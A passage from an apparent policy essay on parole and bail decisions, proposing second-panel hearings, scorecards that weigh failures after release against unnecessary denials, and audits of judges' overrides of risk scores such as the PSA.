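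Such a report should separate people who left prison a few months after their last refusal from those who left years later, because a recent refusal is easier to judge by conduct after release. It could not cover life prisoners who are never released. Some people may object to the state tracking those who have completed their sentences, but publishing only group totals would address much of that concern, and the police already hold the arrest records.

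A second hearing could reveal outcomes sooner. A second panel would hear a sample of cases without knowing the first panel's decisions. The sample would have to include some people whom the first panel had released, or the second panel would know that every case was a denial. Suppose the second panel hears 200 denied cases and grants release in 40. If 6 of the 40 fail, the board has found 34 unnecessary denials. It has learned little about the other 160, since the second panel presumably chose the safest people to release.

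Comparing two panels' decisions on the same cases can also show how consistent they are before anyone leaves prison. If each panel grants release in 20% of cases, and the second would release 20% of the people the first denied, their decisions are no more consistent than a lottery with the same odds. Even if the panels agreed, both could be wrong. New York's ordinary second hearings are not a good substitute because those panels know about the earlier denial.

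Repeat hearings take up commissioners' time and could distress victims who have to speak twice. The second panel could use a recording of the first hearing, but then it could not ask its own questions. Offering someone release and then withdrawing it because of an experiment would be unfair, so the first panel's grants should stand and the second panel should only be able to add releases.

### Scorecards with both kinds of mistake

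A board could combine this evidence in a regular scorecard. In the earlier example, the scorecard would list 35 failures after release beside an estimated 183 to 255 unnecessary denials among the 300 cautious overrides. The range comes from assuming that the denied prisoners were between 1 and 2.6 times as risky as similar released ones. Results from a lottery or expiry releases could narrow it.

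Existing reports such as Alabama's do not show how people behave after a refusal. A scorecard would also need a risk score that the board does not control.

Calculating the figures would cost little compared with running hearings, but agreeing on the assumptions could be difficult. Critics may object that an estimated number of needless denials should not offset the suffering of a known victim, so a scorecard can list violent failures separately and leave readers to weigh them against the denials. Anyone who sets a release threshold already makes this tradeoff implicitly. Individual commissioners should probably not get their own scores, because a few unlucky releases could dominate them and increase the fear of blame.

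### Auditing human overrides

Organisations that use a risk score often rely on people to correct its mistakes, and auditors need to know whether those corrections help. An audit that counts only failures after release will favour cautious overrides, because overriding the score to detain someone can prevent a failure but never add one. Lenient overrides can raise the count but never lower it, so an overseer would get the best result by detaining everyone.

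The 300 cautious overrides in the parole example show how misleading this can be. The last column below gives the net benefit, using the same weight for failures as in the lottery.

| True failure rate of the 300 | Failures prevented | Unnecessary denials | Net benefit, in unnecessary denials avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 285 | −200 |
| 10% | 30 | 270 | −100 |
| 15% | 45 | 255 | 0 |
| 39% | 117 | 183 | +480 |

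The overrides in every row would pass a failure-only audit. They would pass a two-sided audit only if the people detained were riskier on average than the threshold allows. Even then, a group of those detentions could have been needless.

Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) evaluated overrides in both directions. They split the Dane County cases by the formula's recommendation and compared judges' mistakes with and without the PSA in each group. When the formula recommended a signature bond, judges set cash bail in 15% of cases without the PSA and 11% with it. When it recommended cash bail, they ordered a signature bond in 57% of cases without the PSA and 48% with it. Accuracy did not improve significantly in either group, and the researchers concluded that judges do not necessarily override the PSA correctly. Because the comparison tests the effect of showing judges the score, it cannot establish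 how many of the 70 remaining cautious overrides were unnecessary.

The same paper also illustrates how easily a careful evaluation can favour caution. It recommends that a judge defer to the formula only if the formula would do better even in the worst case. If the judge set cash bail against the formula, the worst case is that the person would have failed on a signature bond, so the judge's decision almost always stands. If the judge ordered a signature bond against the formula, the outcome is known, and with both mistakes weighted equally, the rule defers to the formula where more than half of these people failed. The rule can therefore readily make a judge stricter but hardly ever more lenient. The paper's advice to follow the PSA only for people with high scores and a violence flag partly reflects this worst-case rule. The 2024 draft mentions minimising the largest possible regret as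 an alternative.

People who override a score also need feedback to improve. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that seeing the correct answer after each case can help people assess their own accuracy and the AI's advice. Judges can get this feedback only on their lenient overrides, so training based on known outcomes would show them when they had been too lenient but not when they had been too strict.

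An auditor can avoid this bias by crediting cautious overrides only when there is outside evidence about the people detained, such as evidence from a lottery, from releases when detention expires, or from similar defendants freed by another judge. Without such evidence, the auditor should record the overrides as untested and report how many there are.
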